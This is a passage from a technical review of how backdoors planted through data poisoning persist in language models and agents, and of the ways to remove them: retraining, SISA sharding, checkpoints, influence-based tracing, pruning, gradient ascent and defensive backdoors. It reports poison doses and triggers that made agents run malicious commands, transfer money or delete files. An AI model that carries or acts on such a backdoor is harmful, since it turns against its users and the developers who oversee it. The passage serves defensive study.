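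The backdoor was weak after pretraining and became much stronger during fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data contained no poison. In one run of the largest model, the attack success rate with the file path was 1.3% after pretraining, while no run was below 83.8% after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. It also scored close to zero when asked for ordinary commands. Pretraining had apparently taught the model to associate the trigger with the malicious command, and fine-tuning then taught it the format it needed to act on that association.

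A poisoned model can therefore pass a test run immediately after pretraining. Tests without the trigger don't help detect poisoning at any stage, because the poisoned models were as capable as clean ones and almost never produced the malicious command on ordinary prompts.

The backdoor could have survived without any special resistance to change, because the clean post-training data contained no examples of the right response to the trigger. Post-training also took much smaller steps than pretraining. The learning rate peaked at 0.001 in pretraining, but was 25 times smaller in supervised fine-tuning and 1,000 times smaller in preference training.

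In a control experiment, Bouger and colleagues trained a backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B for 20 more steps on clean, ordinary web text, about 84 million tokens in total, and the attack success rates of its backdoors also did not fall.

Persistence depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the poisoned documents. With a different style of document, the final attack success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 3.2% for the file path and zero for the rare string. Persistence also depended on the amount of poison. In the largest model, a 0.1% dose with the rare string had given a final success rate of 20.0%. Hu and colleagues tried lower doses in single runs, and the rate was 0.8% at a dose of 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. They attribute the slight rise to chance.

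The smallest dose was 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues made a pretrained model reliably produce gibberish with a similar amount, 420,000 tokens. Training a model to run a malicious command even after full post-training seems harder, since a similar amount of text produced that behaviour on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

Nobody knows whether the rise with model size continues in much larger models. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest they could train had 4 billion parameters. They also planted a single fixed command, so it is unclear whether a backdoor that adapts its actions to the situation would survive as well.

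These experiments show that a developer can't rely on ordinary post-training to remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues used a standard post-training process and didn't try to find or remove backdoors, so a deliberate repair might still work.

### When the poison entered during fine-tuning

How much entanglement matters depends partly on whether the developer still has a clean model to return to. Yu and colleagues planted their backdoors with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small separate set of parameters. The effects of the poisoned and clean samples mix within that set in the same order-dependent way as in any other training, but the developer can delete the set and recover the original model exactly.

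The developer also loses what the model learned from the clean samples and has to repeat the fine-tuning without the poison, which takes little computation with 1,000 samples. The same approach works after ordinary fine-tuning if the developer kept a copy of the model from before it. For a backdoor planted in pretraining, the last clean copy may be the untrained model with random parameters.

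## Retraining without the poison

A developer can train the model again without the poisoned sample. This achieves exact removal, which means producing the model, or the distribution of models, that training without the removed samples would have given. Subtracting the sample's update does not achieve this, because it does not undo the update's effects on later training.

The definition refers to a distribution because training involves random choices. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, call removal successful when two distributions are identical:

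models from training on everything and then removing the samples = models from training without the samples

Retraining from scratch on the remaining data meets this definition automatically, because it is the procedure on the right-hand side. The retrained model may still differ in every parameter from another model trained on the same clean data. Exact removal has to be proved from the training procedure, not by inspecting the parameters, because two different datasets can produce the same model.

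Differential privacy does not meet this standard because each sample still has a small influence on the model. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes approximate unlearning as adjusting the existing parameters so that the model resembles a retrained one.

Bourtoule and colleagues wanted to honour people's requests to delete their personal data, and deliberately excluded poisoning. A victim of poisoning needs the harmful behaviour to disappear, which is a weaker requirement than removing every trace of the poisoned samples.

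### What a full retraining costs

A common estimate is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The largest model Souly and colleagues trained, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, would take about 2 × 10²² operations to retrain. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, retraining would take about 14,000 chip-hours and cost about $28,000.

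On the same assumptions, repeating the 2025 training run of VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters and about 53 trillion tokens, would cost around $440,000. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a plausible size for a leading commercial model, would take about 69 million chip-hours, or about two months on 50,000 chips, and cost roughly $140 million.

These figures cover the computation of one successful pretraining run. The developer also has to repeat post-training and safety testing, and can't use the chips for a new model in the meantime.

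Fine-tuning takes far less compute. One such chip could train an 8-billion-parameter model for one pass over 1,000 samples of 500 tokens each in about a minute, so a developer who still has the model from before fine-tuning has little reason to settle for an approximate repair.

### Returning to a checkpoint

Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If they know when the first poisoned sample entered training, they can go back to the last checkpoint before it and continue without the poison. This is as exact as retraining from scratch, because no poison had influenced the checkpoint. Developers have to restore the optimiser's running averages along with the parameters, and follow the same learning-rate schedule. If the data was in random order, it stays that way after the poisoned samples are removed.

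How much training a developer can save by going back to a checkpoint depends on how late the poison arrived. If it all came from a source added for the last tenth of the run, the developer only has to repeat that tenth. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered through the whole run, the developer has to repeat almost all of it. The developer also has to find the earliest poisoned sample, because a checkpoint saved after an undiscovered one is already poisoned.

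A developer who logged the order of the data and all the random choices can replay the run without the poisoned samples. Replay takes as much computation as retraining from the same checkpoint, because the clean samples need new gradients. But any difference between the old and new models is then due to the poison, whereas two ordinary runs also differ by chance.

Repeating a large training run exactly is hard. Bourtoule and colleagues note that developers often train in parallel without strict synchronisation, so the outcome can vary even when the recorded choices are the same.

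### SISA: retraining only the affected parts

Bourtoule and colleagues propose a training method that makes exact removal cheaper. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the data into S separate shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange of gradients between models.
3. Within each shard, add the data a slice at a time, and save the model before adding each new slice.
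4. Combine the models' predictions, for example by a vote.

To remove a sample, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the copy saved before that model trained on the sample's slice. The voting defence also separates the data, but here the separation is meant to limit how much retraining a repair requires.

The saving shrinks quickly when the unwanted samples are scattered. If K samples fall into shards at random, the expected share of shards that contain at least one is

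share affected = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

This is also roughly the share of the data that the developer has to train on again. For the 250 poisoned documents, it comes to:

| Shards | Shards affected, on average | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | practically 100% |
| 100 | 92 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 221 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 247 | 2.5% |

With 20 shards, the chance that any given shard contains no poisoned data is less than one in 300,000. Using a thousand shards would avoid most of the retraining, but each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data.

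Slicing saves at most a third of a shard's retraining, on average, when the developer removes one sample from a random slice. Each time SISA adds a slice, it also trains again on the earlier ones, so the last stages take longest, and every repair has to repeat them. In the case with 1,000 shards, most affected shards contain a single poisoned document, so slicing would reduce the work from 22% of a full retraining to about 15%.

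Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. Removing 8 samples from a set of purchase records was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and removing 18 from a set of house number photos was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, removing 39 samples was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points. SISA was no faster than retraining from scratch when there were more than about three removals per shard, or 60 with 20 shards.

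Starting every model from the same pretrained network recovered much of the accuracy. With ten shards of CIFAR-100, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point. However, SISA can't remove poison from the pretrained network, because that network isn't part of any shard.

A developer who can guess which data will have to be removed can retrain fewer shards. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the samples that people are most likely to want deleted. Poisoned data is most naturally grouped by source. If all 250 documents came from one website and the developer had kept each website within one shard, only one of the 20 shards would need retraining. An attacker who published on hundreds of sites would undo this advantage.

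### Data designed to make removal expensive

An attacker can also try to increase the computation needed to remove data. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) tested this in *Hard to Forget* on a method that tries to avoid retraining. For each removal, the method uses the influence function to approximately correct the model, then updates an upper bound on the accumulated error. Once that bound passes a set threshold, the method retrains from scratch. Noise added during the original training hides the small errors that remain, so the result is provably hard to distinguish from a retrained model.

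Marchant and colleagues studied an attacker who contributed slightly altered training data and then asked for it to be removed, one sample at a time. They counted how many removals the method could handle before it had to retrain.

| Data | Removals before retraining, ordinary data | Removals before retraining, crafted data |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s only | 132 | 8.2 |
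| Clothing images | 119 | 38.9 |
| Activity data from phone sensors | 42.2 | 9.0 |

In one configuration of the classifier for 3s and 8s, every removal caused a full retraining. Accuracy barely changed in any of these tests, so a developer watching only accuracy would have noticed nothing. Making the model less sensitive to its data allowed more removals before retraining. The most resistant configuration handled 512 crafted removals, but it was about four percentage points less accurate than the most accurate one.

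The experiments used logistic regression, a simple linear model for which such guarantees exist. Marchant and colleagues did not attack SISA, where the number of shards limits the harm the same kind of attack could do. Even if an attacker spread 250 samples across 250 of 1,000 shards, the developer would retrain 250 models instead of the expected 221.

A developer who finds all the poison at once can also remove it in one batch and retrain once. If the developer finds it in stages, each discovery may require another retraining, which adds to the expense.

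### Retraining removes only the poison that has been found

Exact removal covers only the samples that the developer removes. Any poison left in the dataset goes into the new model, which may learn the same backdoor again. The developer therefore has to find the poison first, whereas a person who requests deletion names the data to remove.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) coined the term "corrective unlearning" for removing the effect of all the manipulated samples when the developer has identified only some of them. They measure success by accuracy on the affected inputs, such as images with the trigger, and check separately that accuracy on other inputs has not fallen.

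In their main backdoor test, 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 carried a small mark and a wrong label. The team removed a random share of these poisoned images, from 10% to 100%, and retrained from scratch. Retraining brought no improvement when they removed less than 80%, so little more than 100 remaining images could sustain the backdoor. It worked fully when they removed all 500. Results were similar with 100 poisoned images in total, and on a set of medical scans.

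The team also tested a second kind of corruption, in which they swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. Unlike with the trigger, each additional mislabelled image they found and removed made the retrained model somewhat better. The correctly labelled cats still taught the model what cats look like, whereas hardly any clean images contained the trigger.

The number of poisoned samples left behind may therefore matter more than the share removed. In pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents created a backdoor and 100 did not. A developer who found 150 of the 250 would have a good chance of avoiding the backdoor by retraining without them. If the attacker had planted 1,000, removing the same 60% would leave 400, and the developer would have to find 900 to get down to 100.

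The developer doesn't know how many documents are poisoned, but could estimate the number by inspecting a random part of the data, as Goel and colleagues suggest. For a corpus of about 155 million documents, carefully inspecting 1% would mean reading 1.55 million and would turn up two or three of the 250 poisoned ones. The developer could then search for similar documents, but Goel and colleagues point out that, according to learning theory, this is unlikely to find the rest if the known samples are few and the manipulation is well hidden.

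*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the conclusion that a retrained model is no longer the gold standard when some of the manipulated data is unknown.

### When a partial repair beats retraining

Retraining discards the poisoned samples that have been found, although they are evidence of what the backdoor does. A method that instead uses them to locate the backdoor in the model can weaken it even if other poisoned samples have not been found.

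Goel and colleagues found one such method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, that worked on their backdoor. It shrinks parameters that matter much more to the known poison than to the training data as a whole. It worked when only 10% of the poison was known, but accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by about nine percentage points. The method failed completely on the swapped labels. For the backdoor, a few parameters were up to about 800 times as important to the known poison as to the rest of the data, while for the swapped labels no ratio reached 200. This fits the idea that a backdoor can be concentrated in a few parts of the network while a general confusion is spread throughout it.

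*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) refined the method's measure of importance to make it less prone to extreme values, which had led the older method to shrink parameters the model needed. It also changed when the repair stops. The repair shrinks more and more parameters until the model gives the attacker's label to the known poison only a fifth as often as before. Reducing that rate to zero would damage the model, because about a tenth of the poisoned images really did belong to the attacker's chosen class.

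In their main result, this repair healed 93.72% of the poison, compared with 40.68% for retraining. These figures give a model's accuracy on test images that contain the trigger, judged by their true labels, as a percentage of the accuracy reached by a model retrained without any of the poison. A model with no repair already scores 18.24%, since it still classifies some triggered images correctly.

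The two figures are averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images and between 10% and 100% of the poison found. The retraining average of two fifths combines near-complete failures with cases where the developer found all the poison and retraining worked, so it does not show how much of a backdoor retraining typically repairs. The standard deviation was 32 percentage points for retraining and 2 for Potion.

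| Data and trigger | No repair | Retraining without the known poison | Potion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small mark | 18.2% | 40.7% | 93.7% |
| Imagenette, small mark | 12.6% | 25.8% | 97.3% |
| Imagenette, wave pattern over the whole image | 14.3% | 26.2% | 80.8% |
| Imagenette, mark in a random corner | 56.3% | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet, small mark | 11.0% | 39.8% | 70.8% |

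Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The team chose the settings for CIFAR-10 and used them unchanged on the other datasets, so the results on those datasets are a fair test. The repair worked less well on the wave pattern, which is blended into the whole image, and on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

On the CIFAR datasets, Potion lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average, while retraining left it unchanged. Potion was fast, taking 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 instead of 141. With only one poisoned image known, it healed 68% on the CIFAR datasets but achieved nothing when the mark moved between corners.

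These tests show only how models respond to a known trigger, so they don't establish that the repair has removed the backdoor from the parameters. Schoepf and colleagues also tested only image classifiers. Retraining is still the better remedy when the developer has identified all the poisoned data, but the comparison shows that it can be a poor benchmark when some of that data remains unidentified.

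### Tracing poison from one observed failure

The developer may not have identified any poisoned training samples. More often, someone notices that the model has done something wrong. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one such failure and looks for the training samples that caused it.

Ordinary influence scores did this badly in their tests, so they look at how the scores change:

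1. Calculate the influence of every training sample on the model's wrong answer.
2. Pair the failed input with a different, random label and distort it, for instance by blurring or rotating the image.
3. Calculate the influence scores again. For poisoned samples they tend to collapse, because the new version no longer connects the trigger with the attacker's label.
4. Repeat with other distortions, and flag the training samples whose scores fall sharply almost every time.
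5. Retrain without the flagged samples.

The team tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 125 to 500 poisoned images. After retraining, every attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. The next best detection methods achieved this in three of the six cases.

| Dataset and attack | Share of the poison flagged | Share of flagged images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pattern over the whole image | 100% | 13.3% |
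| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small mark | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, pattern over the whole image | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, clean-label | 62.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, small mark | 96.9% | 37.3% |

Most of the flagged images were clean. In the first row, the method flagged about 3,800 images, of which 500 were poisoned. These mistakes do little harm in retraining, because losing several per cent of the clean data lowers accuracy only slightly. Methods that push the model away from the flagged samples or shrink the associated parameters did more damage, because they also degraded what the model had learned from the clean images.

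In the clean-label experiments, finding a fifth of the poison was enough because the method had found the images the attack depended on. The attack failed every time the team removed those images, and succeeded every time they removed the other four fifths of the poison instead. Yang and colleagues had likewise found that only a small part of a clean-label attack's images were necessary. These results don't contradict those of Goel and colleagues, who removed a random part of the poison from an attack in which any of the images could implant the backdoor.

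Tracing the poison from a failure of the finished model also worked better than tracing it from a known poisoned sample. On CIFAR-10, tracing from one of the clean-label attack's poisoned training images left the attack fully effective. On Imagenette, with a small mark as the trigger, using five failures instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were poisoned from 49% to 67%, and using ten made little further difference.

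Nobody has shown that this method scales to language models. It needs a gradient for every training sample. A pretraining run calculates each of those gradients about once, so searching the whole corpus would take roughly as much computation as retraining, and any retraining would add to that. Shortcuts could reduce the computation, but influence scores for language models are already unreliable at finding the documents from which a model learned a fact.

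The method also wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean images on CIFAR-10 with the small mark. At that rate, it would flag nearly 8 million clean documents in the corpus with 250 poisoned ones. Discarding them might be acceptable for general ability, but it could remove the only source of many rare facts. Li and colleagues also relied on distortions that suit images, and it isn't obvious which changes to a text would break the link with an unknown trigger while leaving ordinary influences intact.

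### Training with later removal in mind

If a developer suspects certain data before training, the training program can confine its effects to a part of the model that is easy to delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this inside a single network. In simplified form, the method multiplies each sample's gradient by a mask:

change in parameter j from sample i = −η · mᵢⱼ · gᵢⱼ

Here gᵢⱼ is the sample's gradient for that parameter, η is the learning rate, and mᵢⱼ is usually either 1, which lets the sample change the parameter, or 0, which prevents it. For example, a developer could let text from open comment sections change only one block of parameters, and delete that block if the text turned out to be poisoned.

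The developer has to choose the masks before or during training, so someone or something has to label the data that needs special treatment. The label could be a source, a date or a contributor instead of "poisoned", as long as the labeled data includes the poisoned documents. Poisoned documents without the label train the rest of the model as usual.

Deleting the block is not exact removal either, because while the block is in the network, it affects the model's output on clean text and therefore the gradients that update the other parameters. SISA avoids this by keeping its models completely separate, but each one then trains on less data.

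Modular models combine a shared base with parts trained on particular datasets, and the developer can detach a part later. FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has this design. Detaching a part completely removes the influence of its data only if the data affected nothing else in the model. This requires that the developer trained the part separately, with the base frozen, and that no other component learned from the part's outputs, including the component that decides which parts to use for an input. If those conditions hold, the remaining model is the same as if the dataset had never been added, and the developer doesn't need to retrain it.

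This works well for a hospital's records or a publisher's archive, whose boundaries are known from the start. It does little against poison scattered through general web text, because developers use that text to train the shared base. To remove 250 documents from that text, they would still have to find them, retrain the base, and probably retrain the attached parts too, since those had learned to work with the old base.

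## Repairing a poisoned model without retraining

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it may do nothing against a backdoor unless the developer first finds most of the poisoned data. A developer can instead adjust the poisoned model's parameters, which is usually much faster. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) timed 22 unlearning methods on an image classifier, and 17 of them took less than a tenth as long as retraining. But the repairs below have no proof that they work, so the developer has to rely on tests, and a model can pass the most obvious test while keeping part of its backdoor.

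### Removal and suppression

A repair removes a backdoor if the repaired model responds to the trigger as a model trained without the poison would. It merely suppresses the backdoor if the attacker's output stops appearing in tests but the parameters still contain what produced it. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, set a similar standard for complete unlearning, requiring that no backdoor effects remain and that the model do about as well on ordinary tasks as a clean one.

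The usual test is to add the trigger to some inputs and measure the attack success rate. A low rate can mean that the repair removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. The rate can also be low when the model has a new fault, because it counts only the output that the attacker wanted.

The attack success rate alone can make a repair look excellent when the model still misclassifies many triggered inputs. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) reports an example in a 7-billion-parameter model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, where the trigger was a rare sentence structure. After one repair, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered reviews from outside the attacker's class that the model put into it, was 6%. But the model classified only 67% of all triggered reviews correctly, compared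 with 79% for a model retrained on clean data. If the two classes were equally common, the repaired model misclassified about 60% of the triggered reviews that belonged to the attacker's class. The trigger now pushed reviews away from that class instead of towards it. These figures are averages over three runs that varied widely.

A stricter test therefore compares all of the model's outputs with those of a retrained model. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 repaired models with 100 retrained ones and measured how far apart the two groups' predictions were for each image. A score of zero means the predictions are indistinguishable. This test is too expensive for large language models, and a developer who had even one retrained model would not need the repair.

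Comparing a repaired model's parameters with a retrained model's, instead of comparing their outputs, doesn't help much. In one *MUBox* test, the parameters of two repaired classifiers were equally far from the retrained model's, but one classifier was right on 91.5% of test images and the other on 82.4%.

Examining a repaired model's internal activity can reveal traces of a backdoor that no longer show in its behavior. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that transferred money whenever the user connected from a certain range of internet addresses. After a repair, the agent behaved normally on those addresses. The team estimated which words each layer's activity made the model more likely to produce, and found that words connected with the backdoor were still among the ten that intermediate layers promoted most. They showed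 this for one repaired model, and such traces may be too weak to matter.

Zhu and colleagues report that many apparently repaired models still contained backdoors an attacker could recover, while clean models were much more resistant to the same test.

### What each repair needs

The main repairs differ in what the developer has to know or possess.

| Repair | Poisoned samples | Trigger | Clean data |
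|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | not needed | not needed | needed |
| Pruning | helpful | helpful | needed |
| Gradient ascent on the poison | needed | not needed separately | usually needed |
| Training the model to ignore the trigger | not needed | needed, or a good estimate | needed |
| Installing a stand-in backdoor and unlearning it | not needed | not needed | needed |

### Fine-tuning on clean data

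The simplest repair is to continue training on data the developer trusts, in the hope of removing the backdoor. Clean samples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them weakens the backdoor only if it happens to change components that the backdoor uses.

In *Pick Your Poison* (2023), Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired poisoned image classifiers with trusted images amounting to 1% to 2.5% of the training data, or 500 to 1,250 images for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Their repair worked against all the existing attacks they examined, but backdoors in larger models were harder to remove, and attacks designed with the defence in mind could still succeed.

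The results for language models are less consistent. Clean training nearly eliminated the German-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia. But it left the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B intact in Bouger and colleagues' control experiment, and it strengthened the backdoor in the agents that Hu and colleagues studied. The experiments used different models, backdoors and amounts of training, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

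A developer can try fine-tuning with a higher learning rate or for longer. Huang and colleagues cite 2022 work which argues that sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning can remove backdoors in some settings. But it can also erase useful knowledge that the small clean dataset does not cover.

Another variation, called fine-mixing, averages the suspect model's parameters with those of a clean model before fine-tuning. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires a trustworthy model with a compatible architecture. A developer who has one could go back to it, so averaging is worthwhile mainly when the suspect model has learned something that would be expensive to teach again.

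### Pruning

Pruning deletes the parts of a network that seem to serve the backdoor. Some methods look for neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate, and others for neurons that react unusually strongly to poisoned samples. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset to recover lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues cite *Fine-Pruning* (2018), an early study that found that pruning or fine-tuning alone could fail against sophisticated backdoors, but combining them weakened or removed some.

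Pruning depends on the backdoor having its own separate parts of the model. Zhu and colleagues note that accuracy is hard to preserve when pruning a model whose clean and backdoor features are entangled. The experiments on attention heads had the same problem.

How well Selective Synaptic Dampening works depends heavily on what the model has to forget. The method, which shrinks parameters, worked on Goel and colleagues' image backdoor. Li and colleagues tested it on forgetting clean CIFAR-10 images, using a model that classified 93.2% of test images correctly.

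| What the model had to forget | Test accuracy after dampening | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One whole class | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| 1,000 images from one class | 82.4% | 93.0% |
| 1,000 images from all classes | 50.1% | 92.9% |

Retraining also loses about nine points in the first row, because a model trained without a class gets all of that class's test images wrong. Dampening matched retraining there but ruined the model when the images to be forgotten came from every class. A whole class, like a simple backdoor, probably depends on some parameters much more than the rest of the data does, whereas a thousand scattered images share their parameters with the 49,000 to be kept. Some of the damage may also come from the settings, because the method is sensitive to them and the team used the original paper's settings unchanged.

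### Gradient ascent on known poison

A developer who has identified poisoned samples can use gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on them instead of lowering it. This pushes the model away from the attacker's answer without training it toward the right one. Developers usually combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on clean samples, as in the last stage of Anti-Backdoor Learning.

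A classifier gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Chapagain and colleagues explain that gradient ascent on a poisoned sample lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises the score of every other class in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a news classifier is given a sports article with the trigger and assigns a probability of 97% to world news, which is the attacker's class, 2% to business, and 0.5% each to sport and science. If training could adjust the scores directly, the score for business would initially rise four times as fast as the score for sport. The model could then end up classifying sports articles with the trigger as business news, and the attack success rate would not include these errors.

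Gradient ascent can also raise the loss on the poison indefinitely, and most versions have no stopping rule like Potion's. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested gradient ascent, with and without ordinary training on the remaining images, in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most runs either barely changed the model's predictions on the images to be forgotten or severely damaged the model. When the goal was to forget just ten random images, some runs seemed to succeed, but a developer would have had to choose the right learning rate and stopping point without the retrained models that the researchers used to identify them. For another set, containing 0.2% of the data, a few runs improved the model somewhat without breaking it, but they took about a quarter as much computation as retraining.

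The team blames similarities between the samples to be forgotten and those to be kept, and gives a small example. A simple classifier learns from samples at four positions: five negative samples at A, four positive at B, one negative at C and four positive at D. It can't classify all of them correctly, so it misclassifies the single sample at C. The developer then wants it to forget two of the four samples at D.

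After retraining, the classifier still misclassifies C but gets the other 11 of the 12 remaining samples right. With gradient ascent, the reversed gradients of the two unwanted samples at D exactly cancel the gradients of the two that should stay. The samples at D then have no net effect on training, so the boundary shifts, and the classifier gets C right but both remaining samples at D wrong, for a total of 10 right out of 12. Further training on those 12 samples may not repair it, because the new boundary can be a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss.

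All the samples to be forgotten in these experiments were ordinary. A backdoor should cause less cancellation because hardly any clean samples contain the trigger, which may partly explain why gradient ascent worked in Anti-Backdoor Learning. Clean-label poison and swapped labels are closer to the example, since the poisoned images look like the clean images the model should still recognise.

Tests on actual poison have also gone badly. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tried several approximate methods on image classifiers and language models, and gave each method the poisoned samples. Some of the attacks lowered general accuracy, and others targeted particular inputs. The methods failed to remove the effects even with a fairly large compute budget. Li and colleagues later concluded that some methods do work on poisoned image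 classifiers, but that how well they work depends heavily on the attack. A developer therefore can't choose a method by its record on ordinary deletion requests.

### Training the model to ignore the trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it by fine-tuning on clean samples that have the trigger inserted but keep their original labels or continuations. Unlike gradient ascent, this gives training a definite target, and the loss is lowest when the trigger makes no difference to the model's output.

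Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors from language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in this way. They trained each model for 20 steps on web text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the passages. About 205 triggered passages were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. Scores on three standard benchmarks were mostly within about a point of those of models given the same amount of ordinary training. On the assumptions used above for the cost of retraining, repairing an 8-billion-parameter model would take about three hours on one chip and cost around $6.

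Chapagain and colleagues developed a more elaborate version for text classifiers. It gives the model each clean text twice, with and without the trigger, and minimises the sum of four terms:

repair loss = loss on clean texts + difference in predictions + 0.1 · difference in internal representations + 0.05 · squared distance from the poisoned model's parameters

The two difference terms are zero if the trigger changes nothing. The last term keeps the repaired model close to the poisoned one. In one test, leaving that term out raised the share of triggered texts that the model moved into the attacker's class from 9% to 41%.

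The developer needs to know the trigger or have a good estimate of it. In the experiments, a detector searched the training data for small, tight clusters of unusual samples, and the team estimated the trigger from words, phrases or sentence structures that were common in those clusters. Attackers had poisoned 10% of the samples outside their target class. With much less poison, there might be no visible cluster. A wrong estimate would teach the model to ignore the wrong pattern.

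The team tested 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, using five models of up to 7 billion parameters. They judged each repair by how close the repaired model's accuracy on triggered texts came to that of a retrained model. They report that their method beat the best alternative in 30 of the 45 combinations. In the film review example, their method came within 0.4 percentage points of the retrained model's accuracy on triggered texts, while the repair that had reversed the trigger's effect came within 12 points.

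The method failed badly in one case, when the trigger was sentence structure. A news classifier built on Mistral 7B was right on 47% of triggered articles after the repair, compared with 79% after retraining, and the best alternative did no better. The team didn't measure how accurately the detector had found the poison, so a poor estimate of the trigger may have caused the failure. The team also tested only classifiers. Extending the method to generated text would mean comparing many successive predictions with and without the trigger.

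### Removing an unknown backdoor by way of a known one

Developers rarely know the trigger that activates an attacker's backdoor, but they can plant a backdoor of their own and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that this also disables the attacker's. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted both backdoors, so they could check how training the model to ignore one affected the other.

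Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Two switched the output to French or German, two made the text positive or negative in tone, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then removed one backdoor at a time and tested the other seven.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the case also suppressed the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the team removed a backdoor of any other kind, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor noticeably affected some of the others. The team suggests that producing a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing a text's style.

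To explain the pattern, the team measured how much a repair changed each attention head's and MLP's response to triggered text. Removing one backdoor suppressed another only if it changed these components by nearly the same amounts as removing the other backdoor directly would have. The other backdoor's attack success rate typically stayed high until the two sets of changes were close enough, then fell sharply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets and the remaining success rate averaged 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. A developer can't use this distance to check whether a repair has worked on an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

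The similarity of the triggers may explain part of the effect. All eight were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore such sequences. When the team replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor hardly affected the positive-text backdoor. The team attributes this to the choice of backdoors, since these two had little in common to begin with, but it tested only that pair.

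Huang and colleagues studied the same idea with a wider range of triggers, in agents built on Qwen3-8B that used email, banking and file tools. The triggers were the user's location, internet address, language or formal style, and the planted actions included deleting files and changing a password. In each of 115 experiments, the team planted an original backdoor, then fine-tuned the agent to install a second, "defensive" one with a different trigger and a different action. The defensive backdoor failed to install in 15 cases. The other 100 ended as follows:

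| Original backdoor after the defensive one was installed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Agent recognised the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
| Partly working | 10 |
| Still working | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the original trigger set off the defensive backdoor's action at least half the time. The team also found the same effect in some of the 56 cases it had counted as erased. A defender should therefore choose a harmless action for the defensive backdoor, because the attacker's trigger may set it off.

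The original backdoor never fully survived when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. This may be partly because the team had trained the agents to announce each trigger with a set phrase, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. A real attacker has no reason to include such an announcement, so the two backdoors could have been more closely linked in the experiment than they would be in practice.

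The second step was to unlearn the defensive backdoor. This left the original backdoor with an attack success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 follow-up runs. It worked in 21 of 22 runs in which the agent learned to ignore the trigger and continue the user's task, and in 14 of 18 in which it learned to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action. There were too few runs to establish that learning to ignore the trigger works better. The runs also over-represented original backdoors that had not fully survived the first step, so the success rate could be lower for those that had.

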